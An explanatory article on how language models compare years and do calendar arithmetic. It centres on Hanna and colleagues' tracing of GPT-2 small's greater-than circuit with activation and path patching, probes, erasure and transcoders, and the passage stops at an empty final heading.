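# How language models compare years and do calendar arithmetic

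## What does a date question require, and how can researchers see how a model answers it?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Dates are common in the text it learns from, and it acquires some skill with them. Given the start year of a war, it can supply a later end year. It can often name the month six months after August, and it can sometimes count the days between two dates. It learns all of this from examples, since nobody programs a calendar into the network.

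Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, use date questions as test cases because the correct method is short enough to write out in full. They can then ask whether a model follows that method, uses a collection of narrower rules, or reproduces cases from its training text. Most of the evidence about these computations comes from small and mid-sized models that anyone can download and inspect, chiefly GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019) and Llama-3.1-8B (Meta, 2024). Findings from these two models may not apply to the largest current systems.

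### Three date tasks

The simplest task is to choose a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at which two digits the model predicted next. The prompt already supplies the century, so a correct procedure only has to compare the last two digits with 32, and any number from 33 to 99 is correct. Comparing whole dates takes more steps. *DateSAT* (2026), which sets out a formal logic for dates, orders them as a dictionary orders words, comparing the years first, then the months if the years are equal, and then the days if the months are equal too.

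Moving along a cycle takes a different kind of arithmetic, called modular arithmetic, which starts again after a fixed number (12 for months, 7 for weekdays). In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions like "what month is six months after August?" To calculate the answer, we can number the months from 1 to 12. August is 8, and 8 + 6 = 14, which is past the end of the year, so we subtract 12 to get 2, or February. The 14 is called the pre-modulo sum, and passing the end of the cycle is called wrap-around. Long offsets can wrap around more than once. Twenty months after October gives 10 + 20 = 30, and subtracting 12 twice leaves 6, which is June. Weekdays work the same way. If Monday is 1, three days after Friday gives 5 + 3 = 8, and subtracting 7 leaves 1, which is Monday.

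Counting the days between two dates takes more than simple subtraction because months differ in length. From March 15 to June 22 there are 16 days left in March, 30 in April, 31 in May and 22 in June, which makes 99. A correct procedure therefore needs a table of month lengths and the leap-year rule. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), which tests when models should hand a calculation to an outside program, rates a count within one month as easy (January 3 to January 18 is 15 days) and a count across a month boundary or a leap day as harder. February 25 to March 10 is 14 days in 2024 and 13 in 2023. Adding months to a date can also produce a date that doesn't exist, such as February 31 for one month after January 31, so a complete procedure needs a convention for these cases. *DateSAT* treats such invalid results as the central problem in defining date arithmetic.

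### From the prompt to the next token

GPT-2 and Llama are both transformers, the network design behind most modern language models. A transformer receives a year as tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, rather than as a number. GPT-2 splits 1732 into 17 and 32, for example. Frequent strings get their own tokens, so GPT-2 keeps 1700 and most twentieth-century years whole. Hanna and colleagues left such years out of their prompts for this reason. Other tokenisers split text differently. In *Date Fragments* (2025), one splits the string 03122025 into 031, 220 and 25, ignoring the boundaries between day, month and year.

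The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector then passes through the layers, and every layer adds something to it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector at a token's position before layer $\ell$, then after the layer it is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that its additive form makes the network tractable. The final vector is the starting vector plus everything the components added, so researchers can ask what each one contributed.

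Attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) update the vector that the model holds at each position in the text. An attention head weights the current and earlier positions and copies information from them to the current one. An MLP processes the vector at each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in that vector and adds its own fixed vector to the output, scaled by the strength of the response. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP of 3,072 neurons.

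This constrains how the model can solve the year task. GPT-2 predicts the end year at the last token of the prompt, the second 17, and the start year's 32 is four tokens back. An MLP at the last position can't read earlier positions, so an attention head must bring information about 32 forward before an MLP there can favour later years. Hanna and colleagues found attention heads and MLPs with these roles. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, a step called unembedding. This produces the logits, one score per candidate token. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. A model that does the task well gives most of its probability to the tokens from 33 upward.

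### Tools for looking inside

The logit lens applies the unembedding step early, to the residual stream partway through the network or to the output of one component. This shows which tokens' scores that vector would raise or lower. If an MLP's output raises the scores of 33 through 99 and lowers those of numbers below 33, that MLP is a good candidate for the part that does the comparison. The method works less well in early layers, where the vectors may not yet be in the form that the unembedding step decodes.

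Researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) to visualize a model's vectors. They collect the vectors from many prompts that differ in their start year, find the directions along which these vectors vary most, and plot the vectors along two of them. Years might fall in order along a curve, or weekdays around a ring. But PCA picks directions by amount of variation, and the vectors can vary a great deal along a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

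A probe is a simple function that a researcher trains to read a quantity from the model's activations, the internal vectors that a prompt produces. To estimate a start year, a probe might take a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. If its estimates are good on prompts outside its training set, the vector contains the year in a form the probe can read. The probe should be simple because an elaborate one can compute the answer itself. Barez and colleagues describe one safeguard, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success with the real labels is only weak evidence that the vector contains the year.

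Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction and try to name what those texts have in common. Two training runs on the same data can produce substantially different dictionaries.

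Ablation and patching change the model's computation. Ablating a component or direction removes its contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many prompts, so that researchers can see how the output changes. Patching replaces it with the activation from a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a method that is easy to apply to dates. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether a war began in 1732 or 1750. They run the model on the 1750 prompt and save the output of one attention head. Then they run it on the 1732 prompt, but overwrite that head's output with the saved one. If the model now favours years after 1750, the head carries the start year. If the output doesn't change, they try the next component.

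Repeating such tests across a whole model can isolate a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. But patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, and it provides no evidence about prompts unlike those in the experiment.

### Information present and information used

A probe that reads the start year from a vector shows that the year is there, but not that anything later in the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a probe can find information a network doesn't need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Then they trained probes to tell past from present in the networks' sentence vectors. For one of the networks,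 the probe was right 82.8% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. When they trained the same network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, the probe was right 82.9% of the time.

Much of the surplus information came from the word vectors used to start training. In a related comparison, when the researchers started with random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. These were older networks, but the lesson also applies to transformers, because a transformer's residual stream keeps information from earlier steps whether or not later steps need it.

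To test whether a model uses the year direction, researchers can remove it. If this ruins the model's choice of end year, the model was probably using the direction, provided that the removal did not damage something else. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour does not prove that the model wasn't using the direction, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or have another route to the answer. Some models also contain backup heads, which do little until an ablation disables the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so measuring only the final output would have badly underestimated the original component's contribution.

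Patching and ablation can also disagree with each other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that in some cases patching any single component flips the answer but removing any single one does not. Suppose the correct answer leads by one point, and two components supply half a point each. Removing one component shrinks the lead to half a point, so the answer stays the same. Replacing that component's output with one from another prompt that pushes a full point the other way makes the lead minus half a point, so the answer flips. Both results are correct, because patching tests whether the component can change the answer, while ablation tests whether the answer depends on that component alone.

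An intervention gives better evidence when its predicted effect is more specific. If a direction supplies the start year, changing its value from 32 to 50 should move the model's cut-off to 50. An intervention that only disrupts the output is compatible with many other explanations.

### Recall, partial rules and general procedures

Even when a model gives the right date and researchers can show which components it used, those components could be doing any of several things.

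Recall means that the model has stored the case, or one very like it, and retrieves the answer. Twelve starting months and twelve offsets make only 144 questions, and seven weekdays and seven offsets make only 49, few enough for a network to store as a table. Day counts would be much harder to store, because an ordinary year contains more than 66,000 pairs of different dates. If a model relies on recall, its accuracy should depend on how often a case appears in its training text and drop steeply for rare combinations, even when the arithmetic is easy.

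A general procedure applies the same steps to any values, so it should work as well for an obscure year as for a famous one, and as well for an offset of twenty months as for two. The model can still make errors, for instance by misreading an odd date format, but they should come from how it reads the date rather than from the particular numbers.

Partial rules lie between the two, and the best worked-out example comes from ordinary arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for this task. Most of these neurons followed a recognisable rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Others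 respond when a number is even, or when it falls within certain limits. No single rule yields 158, but several raise its logit at once, so it ends up with the highest logit. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

The researchers tested the idea by switching off one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on the prompts that the rule should cover fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. Disabling a step of a general procedure should hurt every input that needs the step, so this selective damage suggests that the model was not using one. With no rules switched off, the prompts that the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' combined push toward the correct answer was slightly weaker.

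A model that has learned only partial rules should therefore succeed on many new inputs and fail where those rules don't hold. For example, a model that treats every month as 30 days long would correctly count 40 days from April 10 to May 20. From March 15 to June 22 it would count 97, two too few, because March and May have 31 days. A model that adds offsets but handles the wrap from December to January badly would be reliable on two months after March but not on two months after December. A single accuracy score would hide these patterns, so useful tests sort errors by type.

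A model may use different methods for different steps. To find the month six months after August, it could add 8 and 6 with a method that works for any pair of numbers, then rely on a stored link from 14 to February. Such a model would add 10 and 20 correctly but still give the wrong month for twenty months after October if it had no link from 30 to June.

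## How does GPT-2 small choose an end year later than the start year?

Choosing an end year is the easiest of the date tasks to trace through a network because it takes only one comparison, with no wrap-around or table of month lengths. Hanna and colleagues traced it through GPT-2 small, a 2019 model far less capable than current systems but small enough for researchers to test every attention head and MLP separately.

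### The prompts and the two scores

Every prompt has the form "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the first two digits of the start year and YY is the last two. XX runs from 11 to 17 and YY from 02 to 98. The researchers used FrameNet, a database of English word meanings, to pick 120 nouns for things that can have a duration, such as dynasties, voyages and comas.

The researchers left out years that GPT-2 reads as single tokens, such as 1700. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining start years in each century, so that every prompt has at least one wrong and one right answer. They then generated 10,000 prompts.

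GPT-2's most probable next token was a valid end year every time, and 98.6% of its five most probable tokens were valid too. When the researchers averaged the probabilities over all prompts with the same start year, they found little probability on years up to and including the start year and a sharp rise just after it. The model could also handle the century. When the researchers cut the final 17 from the prompts, 94% of the probability on the 100 most likely tokens went to valid continuations, such as a century no earlier than the first one.

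The probabilities drop again 15 to 20 years after the start year. Comparing the years would not by itself cause this drop, since 1740 and 1799 are both possible end years for a war that began in 1732. Hanna and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learned from its training text how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages usually last. If so, its answers combine a comparison with what it learned about durations.

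A count of right answers can't register small shifts in the probabilities, so the researchers defined two finer scores. Let $s$ be the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ the probability that GPT-2 gives to the two-digit year $y$. Then

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

$$\text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{s+1} - p_{s-1}$$

Both scores run from −1 to 1, and the paper reports them as percentages. To see how they work, suppose that the start year is 1732 and a model gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

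| Next token | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 40 | 99 | not a two-digit year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The years after 32 get a total probability of 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.80, and the years up to 32 get 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. The probability difference is therefore 0.70, or 70%. The cutoff sharpness uses only the years on either side of the start year, 33 and 31, and is 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11, or 11%.

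Cutoff sharpness is necessary because a model could score well on probability difference without using the start year. A model that put all its probability on 99 would have a perfect probability difference on every prompt, but its cutoff sharpness would be zero except when the start year ended in 98.

GPT-2's average probability difference was 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. If all the probability went to two-digit years, this would mean that about 91% of it fell after the start year and 9% on or before it. The average cutoff sharpness was 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points, so the cutoff was much sharper on some prompts than on others. Sharpness can be low even when the cutoff is clear, because GPT-2 spreads its probability over many valid years, and twenty equally likely years would get only 5% each.

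### Patching one path at a time

Ordinary activation patching is too imprecise to trace this computation. For example, MLP 10 is in the second-to-last of GPT-2 small's 12 layers (numbered 0 to 11), so replacing its output also changes the input to the attention heads and MLP in layer 11. If the answer changes, MLP 10 may raise the scores of later years directly, or it may supply something layer 11 needs.

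Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced a method called path patching to separate these two effects. They were studying how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Hanna and colleagues applied it to years, using a second version of every prompt in which 01 replaces the last two digits of the start year. To measure MLP 10's direct effect on the logits for 1732, the steps are:

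1. Run GPT-2 on the normal prompt, with 1732, and save every component's output.
2. Run GPT-2 on the 01 prompt, with 1701, and save those outputs as well.
3. Return to the normal run. In the sum that produces the logits, exchange MLP 10's output for the one from the 01 prompt, but let layer 11 keep reading the original.
4. Compute the new logits and see how far the probability difference has fallen.

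The exchange in step 3 is simple because the final residual stream $h$ is a sum of everything that the components added. If $m_{10}(1732)$ and $m_{10}(1701)$ are MLP 10's two saved outputs, the patched vector is

$$h' = h - m_{10}(1732) + m_{10}(1701).$$

Layer 11 does exactly what it did before, so any change in the answer comes from MLP 10's own contribution to the logits.

Using 01 as the replacement start year makes the effect of patching easy to see. A component that normally makes the years after 32 more likely will, given input from the 01 prompt, make the years after 01 more likely. Those include 02 to 32, which are all wrong for a war that began in 1732. A replacement such as 98 would be much less useful, because the patched component would make 99 more likely, which is still a valid answer.

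The same method works for longer paths. To test whether an attention head in layer 10 matters because of its effect on MLP 10, a researcher recomputes MLP 10 with that head's output from the 01 prompt and everything else from the normal prompt. MLP 10's altered output then goes to both the logits and MLP 11, while the head's other connections keep their normal values. If the probability difference falls, the head contributes to it through MLP 10.

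*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended this to a test for any set of paths. A researcher lists the paths that are thought to matter, feeds the alternative prompt to all the others, and measures how closely the network still matches its original behaviour.

Like ordinary patching, path patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, which here is the last two digits of the start year. The search would miss a component that makes GPT-2 predict a two-digit number if that component gave the same output for both prompts.

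### The circuit

Hanna and colleagues searched backward from the logits. To save computation, they used a smaller set of 490 prompts, five for each start year. They began with the direct paths from all 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs to the logits at the last token. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 1 in layer 9 had the largest effects.

The researchers then looked for the components that supply these MLPs with the start year. They patched paths that run through MLP 11, then paths through MLP 10, and so on down:

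- MLP 11 depended mostly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10.
- MLP 10 depended mostly on MLPs 8 and 9.
- MLP 9 depended mostly on MLP 8 and on head 1 in layer 9. (The heads in a GPT-2 layer run before its MLP, so they can feed it.)
- MLP 8 depended on six heads: heads 1 and 5 in layer 5, head 9 in layer 6, head 10 in layer 7, and heads 8 and 11 in layer 8.

This gives a circuit of seven heads and four MLPs, though the exact membership is a little uncertain. A conference poster by Hanna and colleagues adds an eighth head, head 1 in layer 6. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) also count eight heads when they use this circuit as a reference for testing automated research. They warn that published explanations of circuits can be incomplete.

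The attention heads carry the start year forward. If a war starts in 1732, the heads at the last token attend to the position of the 32. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the heads' outputs, they found a spike at the start year, which means the heads raise the score of 32. But 32 is the wrong answer, because the war has to end after 1732. The spike makes sense if it mainly supplies the start year to the MLPs, which then have to turn "32" into "33 or later".

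MLPs 9 and 10 most visibly favor later end years. Under the logit lens, their outputs raise the scores of the years after the start year, and this cutoff moves as the start year changes. MLP 11 does something similar but raises only about the first 50 years after the start, which for 1732 would be 33 to 82. Hanna and colleagues interpret this as a maximum duration for the event. The probabilities in the model's final output start to drop after only 15 to 20 years, so this limit is probably not the only reason GPT-2 prefers short spans.

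MLP 8 is different. Its output follows the start year, as the heads' outputs do, but it doesn't raise the later years as a group. The researchers suspected that it works mainly by preparing the input for MLPs 9, 10 and 11. To check, they patched each MLP's direct path to the logits separately from its paths through later MLPs, and recorded how much performance fell:

| Component | Scores it raises, by the logit lens | Fall when direct path patched | Fall when paths through later MLPs patched |
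|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | follows the start year, with no clear division between earlier and later years | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | roughly the first 50 years after it | direct path only | no later MLP |

MLP 8 acts mostly through the later MLPs, MLP 10 acts mostly on the logits directly, and MLP 9 does both about equally. Several MLPs therefore build up the comparison in stages, each adding to what the earlier ones wrote into the residual stream.

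The researchers also traced the circuit back to the start year's position. An attention head's output depends on its attention weights, which determine the positions it copies from, and on its values, which are the content it copies. Giving the seven heads values from the 01 prompts completely destroyed the circuit's performance, while disturbing the inputs to their attention weights lowered it by only 15%. So the heads attend to the start year's position in much the same way whatever the year is, and the circuit depends mainly on the content they copy from there. There are some differences in attention. Head 10 in layer 7, for example, attends less to the start year when it is 01. The copied content comes mainly from MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, which process the start year's token before the later heads copy from its position.

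### Testing the circuit

A list of components that matter individually could still leave out something essential, so the researchers tested the whole circuit on all 10,000 prompts. They used the normal prompts as input to the circuit's own paths and the 01 prompts as input to the rest of GPT-2. This test is demanding because most of the network processes the wrong start year, and some of that wrong information also reaches the circuit's MLPs.

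The probability difference was still 72.7%, about 89% of the whole model's 81.7%. The cutoff sharpness was 8%, slightly higher than the original 6.0%. When the researchers added the early components that process the start year's token, the larger circuit scored 71.5%, with a cutoff sharpness of 10.5%. A separate implementation in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) scored a similar 72% on a subset of prompts where the whole model scored 84%.

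These results show that the circuit is mostly sufficient, meaning that it can do most of the task when the rest of the model has the wrong start year. They don't show that the circuit could do the task alone, because the other components were still running and contributing everything that the normal and 01 prompts have in common.

To test whether the circuit is also necessary, the researchers reversed the arrangement, giving the 01 prompts to the circuit and the normal ones to the rest of GPT-2. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so wrong years got more probability than right ones. A model that ignored the start year and spread its probability evenly over all two-digit years would score close to zero on average. We should expect a clearly negative score if GPT-2 now behaves as though the war had begun in 1701, because it would then favour early years, which are wrong for most of the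 start years in the prompts.

The second result is more informative because the answers moved in the direction expected from the false start year. The heads and MLPs outside the circuit had access to the correct year throughout, but they couldn't compensate for the false one.

### How neurons add up to a comparison

MLP 10 has the largest direct effect of the three MLPs that Hanna and colleagues measured, and they searched it for the neurons it uses to raise exactly the years after the start year. The network's design prevents any single neuron from performing the comparison.

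A neuron can only scale its own fixed output vector, and through the unembedding that vector amounts to a fixed list of scores, one for every token. If $a_i(s)$ is neuron $i$'s activation, the strength of its response, when the start year is $s$, and $w_i(y)$ is the score that its output vector gives to year $y$, the neuron's contribution to the logit of $y$ is

$$c_i(s, y) = a_i(s)\, w_i(y).$$

The start year affects only the first factor, so it can make the neuron's pattern stronger or weaker but can't change the pattern's shape. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes how, in transformer MLPs generally, a neuron's output vector ranks tokens in the same order whatever the neuron's activation.

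To compare years, the model must change the pattern of its scores with the start year. When the war begins in 1732, the scores should jump between 32 and 33, and when it begins in 1760, they should jump between 60 and 61. A single fixed pattern can't do this because its jumps are always in the same places. For example, a neuron whose pattern rose steadily from 00 to 99 would raise the scores of later years more for every start year, and 99 the most, but it wouldn't produce a jump that moves with the start year. Cutoff sharpness is meant to detect this failure.

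Several neurons together don't have this limitation, because different start years can activate different combinations of them. The table shows a simplified example with a century of only four years, 31 to 34, and an MLP with three neurons. The top half gives each neuron's fixed pattern, and the bottom half adds up the patterns of the neurons active for each start year.

| | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
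| Neuron A, active for every start year | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Neuron B, active for start years 32 and 33 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron C, active for start year 33 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Total for start year 31** (A) | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total for start year 32** (A + B) | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total for start year 33** (A + B + C) | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In every total, the years after the start year have positive scores and the others have negative ones. The boundary between them moves one column to the right with each later start year, although no neuron's pattern changes. Neuron A alone gives the right answer only when the start year is 31, and neurons B and C each only lower the score of one year. There is no row for a start year of 34 because it would have no valid answer. The researchers dropped the highest year in each century for the same reason.

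A network could produce the patterns in the table without a general idea of numerical order. It could learn them one year at a time, as a stored list, and they would add up in the same way. So finding that a comparison is a sum of neurons' contributions doesn't settle whether GPT-2 compares numbers or retrieves memorised lists of later years.

In the real MLP 10, Hanna and colleagues patched the direct path from each of the 3,072 neurons to the logits and found that they could replace most of them with almost no effect. The few that mattered have varied patterns:

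- The third most important neuron contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the rest.
- The fourth raises late years whatever the start year is.
- The tenth lowers all years, but only when the start year falls in about the last ten years of the century, where few valid answers remain.

None of the ten most important neurons compares two years on its own, but their summed contributions roughly compute greater-than. The sum of the top 100 or 200 neurons, still fewer than 7% of the MLP, comes much closer and rises consistently from the start year to the year after it. The researchers found that neurons in the other MLPs also contribute different parts of the comparison, so the model compares years by adding contributions from neurons within each MLP and across several MLPs.

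*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) similarly describes MLP outputs as collections of small updates to the token scores. Only a few of these updates have much weight for any given input. Nikankin and colleagues later found that Llama3-8B does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" that works on the same principle.

These neuron patterns come from the logit lens, which doesn't fully account for layer normalisation, the rescaling GPT-2 applies to the final residual stream before the unembedding. The researchers therefore measured the ten neurons again by patching their direct paths to the logits and recording how each year's logit changed. The patterns were essentially the same except in size. Patching all ten neurons at once gave the same result as adding up their separate effects, so the sum isn't an artefact of the method.

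### Start years in order

The neurons can respond to the start year only if the vector they read contains it in some form. To see what that form might be, Hanna and colleagues took 97 prompts, each with a different start year, and applied PCA to the vectors that enter MLP 8 at the last token. On the resulting plot the start years appear in order, increasing clockwise. (Weekdays and months form closed circles in some models, which a later section describes.)

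The output of head 10 in layer 7, which belongs to the circuit, has the same kind of order, while the output of head 8 in that layer, which is outside the circuit, has none. The order also exists before any attention head has run, in the vectors that GPT-2 stores for the year tokens, although 02 to 09 form a separate cluster. Since these vectors already encode which years are close to each other, the heads only have to place 02 to 09 in order with the other years and copy the result to the end of the prompt.

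The MLPs might use this order to find the later years. Earlier work on a toy transformer trained to do modular addition gave some reason to expect this, because the model's number representations became orderly only when it stopped memorising its training examples and began to generalise. If GPT-2's comparison relied on a similar structure, that would be some evidence that it uses a general procedure.

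To test this, the researchers first ablated the directions that PCA had found, and GPT-2's performance hardly changed. This may only mean that PCA had selected directions that don't affect the answer. They then used a method from *LEACE* (2023) to remove all linearly readable information about the start year from the attention heads' output, and the probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%.

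The erasure gives the prompts for each start year the same average vector, while changing the vectors as little as possible. *LEACE* proves that when these averages are equal, no linear classifier (a probe that works from weighted sums) can predict the start year better than one that ignores the vector.

The fall of 17 points suggests that GPT-2 relies partly on the linearly readable information to pick later years. The circuit clearly needs the start year, since feeding it the 01 prompts had pushed the score down to −36.6%. But GPT-2 kept most of its ability after the most easily readable form of the start year was removed from the heads' output.

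There are at least two possible explanations. The first is that the MLPs use information about the year that linear erasure doesn't remove. Suppose one number in the vector is always 0 for start year 32, but for start year 50 it is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. Its average is 0 for both years, so a linear probe given only this number can't separate them, but an MLP can because its neurons are nonlinear and can respond to the number's size regardless of its sign. The second explanation is that some information about the year reaches the MLPs by other routes, such as heads outside the circuit. The circuit recovered about 89% of the model's performance in the sufficiency test, so a small contribution from other routes is possible.

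Hanna and colleagues conclude that the ordered structure may not fully explain GPT-2's ability, and say they have no conclusive account of how the MLPs compute greater-than. Their experiments show which heads carry the start year and which MLPs make later years more likely, but not which features of the copied vector activate the right neurons in those MLPs.

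## Does GPT-2's year circuit perform a general comparison?

A circuit that picks later end years for wars might compare any two numbers, or it might work only in sentences like those it learned from. To find out, Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small other prompts in which the right answer depends on the order of numbers, and checked whether the model used the same attention heads and MLPs.

### Where the circuit activates

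The new prompts stay close to the original format. Each contains a number such as 1732 and ends after the first digits of another. The researchers checked which numbers GPT-2 gave higher probability and used path patching to find the components responsible. When those components resembled the year circuit, the researchers replaced the activations on every connection outside that circuit with activations from 01 prompts and measured how much of GPT-2's performance remained. In the table, 32 stands for two digits that varied from prompt to prompt.

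| Prompt | Suitable answers | Answers GPT-2 favoured | Components it used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | above 32 | above 32 | year circuit (98.8% of performance remained) |
| A price that ranges from 1732 dollars to 17 | above 32 | above 32 | year circuit (88.9%) |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | above 32 | above 32 | year circuit (67.8%) and a few others |
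| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | 32 or below | above 32 | year circuit (over 90%) |
| The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7 | below 32 | above 32 | year circuit (over 90%) |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 1632, 16 | below 32 | about equally above and below 32 | a different set |
| 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17 | 05 | often 04 | a different set |
| 1732 is smaller than 17 | above 32 | 32 itself | a different set |

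GPT-2 did well on the first three kinds of prompt, with a probability difference of at least 69% on each. The circuit accounts for almost all of its performance on the reworded war sentence and most of it on prices, so GPT-2 uses the circuit for more than one sentence and for numbers other than dates. Lists of rising years require more than the circuit, because MLP 8 also reads from MLP 7, which depends on head 1 in layer 6 and head 11 in layer 7. With these three components added, the circuit retains 90.3% of the performance on these lists.

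The circuit also activates where it gives wrong answers. A war that ended in 1732 can't have started in 1750, and years BC count down, but GPT-2 chose larger numbers in both cases. Disrupting parts of the circuit improved GPT-2's answers, which is good evidence that the circuit caused the errors.

The circuit activates even when nothing in the prompt calls for a larger number. The researchers gave GPT-2 lists of random years from one century, so any two-digit ending would be a valid continuation. After short lists, GPT-2 mostly predicted a number larger than the last one. This tendency weakened as the lists grew, and after 20 numbers about half of the predictions were smaller.

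One explanation is that the circuit responds more to the form of a text than to its meaning. Writers nearly always put the smaller number first in a range, and a sentence about when a war ended and started looks much like a range. But GPT-2 uses other components for a list of decreasing numbers, and also for the phrase "is smaller than", even though the year circuit would have given valid answers there.

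### A stored table or a numerical comparison

Hanna and colleagues consider two accounts of how the circuit works. It might be a lookup table, in which the heads carry 32 to the end of the prompt and the MLPs raise the probability of the numbers that GPT-2 has memorised as larger than 32. Or the MLPs might use 32's position in an ordered series to raise the probability of whatever comes after it, without GPT-2 having to learn each pair of numbers separately.

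The table wouldn't have to be large. Start years from 02 to 98 form only 4,753 pairs with later end years in the same century. A single neuron can also cover many pairs, because its output pattern includes every possible end year.

Success on new prompts doesn't settle whether the circuit performs a general comparison, because the years and prices in these tests use the same two-digit tokens. A table that lists 33 to 99 under 32 would work equally well for the price of a necklace and the years of a war. The results do make it unlikely that GPT-2 is just recalling the dates of particular wars or completing one familiar sentence. A more informative experiment would give the MLPs a vector halfway between those for 32 and 50. If the mechanism uses numerical position, the cutoff should fall near 41. A table would be more likely to mix its entries for 32 and 50, producing a step at each.

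The failures count against a general comparison. If GPT-2 could tell which of two numbers is larger and use the result freely, it could choose a later year for the end of a war and an earlier one for its start, but it only does the first. This isn't conclusive, since a model could have a sound method of comparison and apply it in the wrong places. But there is little direct support for a numerical method. The start years are arranged in order inside the network, yet GPT-2 kept most of its performance when the researchers removed that information from the heads' output.

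The fall in probability 15 to 20 years after the start year suggests that at least part of the answer comes from memory. If GPT-2 learned which end years tend to follow each start year, it would favour the nearer ones, because few wars in its training text last for decades. However, a general comparison combined with a separate limit on durations would produce the same fall, and MLP 11 appears to apply such a limit. The published curves average over all the nouns, so they can't show whether GPT-2 predicts later end years for a dynasty than for a siege, as it should if it learned durations for each kind of event.

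Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is somewhere between memorisation and generalisation. GPT-2 does more than reproduce stored text. It detects, imperfectly, when a prompt calls for a larger number, finds the number to exceed, and uses a dedicated set of components to produce the answer. But those components may still retrieve memorised facts, and GPT-2's failures with "less than" and with exact answers are evidence against a general mathematical ability.

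### Rules for ranges of years

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), a later re-examination of MLP 10, suggests what an intermediate mechanism could look like. It uses a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder has many features, each with a fixed output pattern like a neuron's, but training pushes it to use only a few at a time, which makes it easier to see what each feature does.

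The researchers ran GPT-2 on 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", one for each two-digit ending, and picked the features whose activation varied most. The top features respond to start years in certain ranges and make the years that follow more likely. They receive the start year through head 1 in layer 9, which is consistent with the original circuit.

A few rules of this kind can add up to an approximate comparison. For example, one feature might respond to start years in the 30s and make end years from 40 upward more likely, while another responds to the 60s and does the same for end years from 70 upward. Such rules are more general than a table with a separate entry for every year, but they aren't a single procedure for all numbers. They resemble the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic in Llama3-8B.

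The researchers tested how many features the task needs by keeping only the most variable ones and setting the rest to zero. They then did the same with MLP 10's original neurons. A handful of features recovered most of GPT-2's performance, but matching that took many more neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, apparently because this feature raises all years about equally.

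Even the full transcoder didn't match the original model, so it misses part of what MLP 10 does. The researchers also scored it by probability difference, which can be high when the transcoder captures only broad ranges of years and doesn't put the cutoff at exactly the right year. The transcoder may therefore be least reliable for explaining how the model separates 32 from 33, the finest part of the task.

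### Searching for the circuit again

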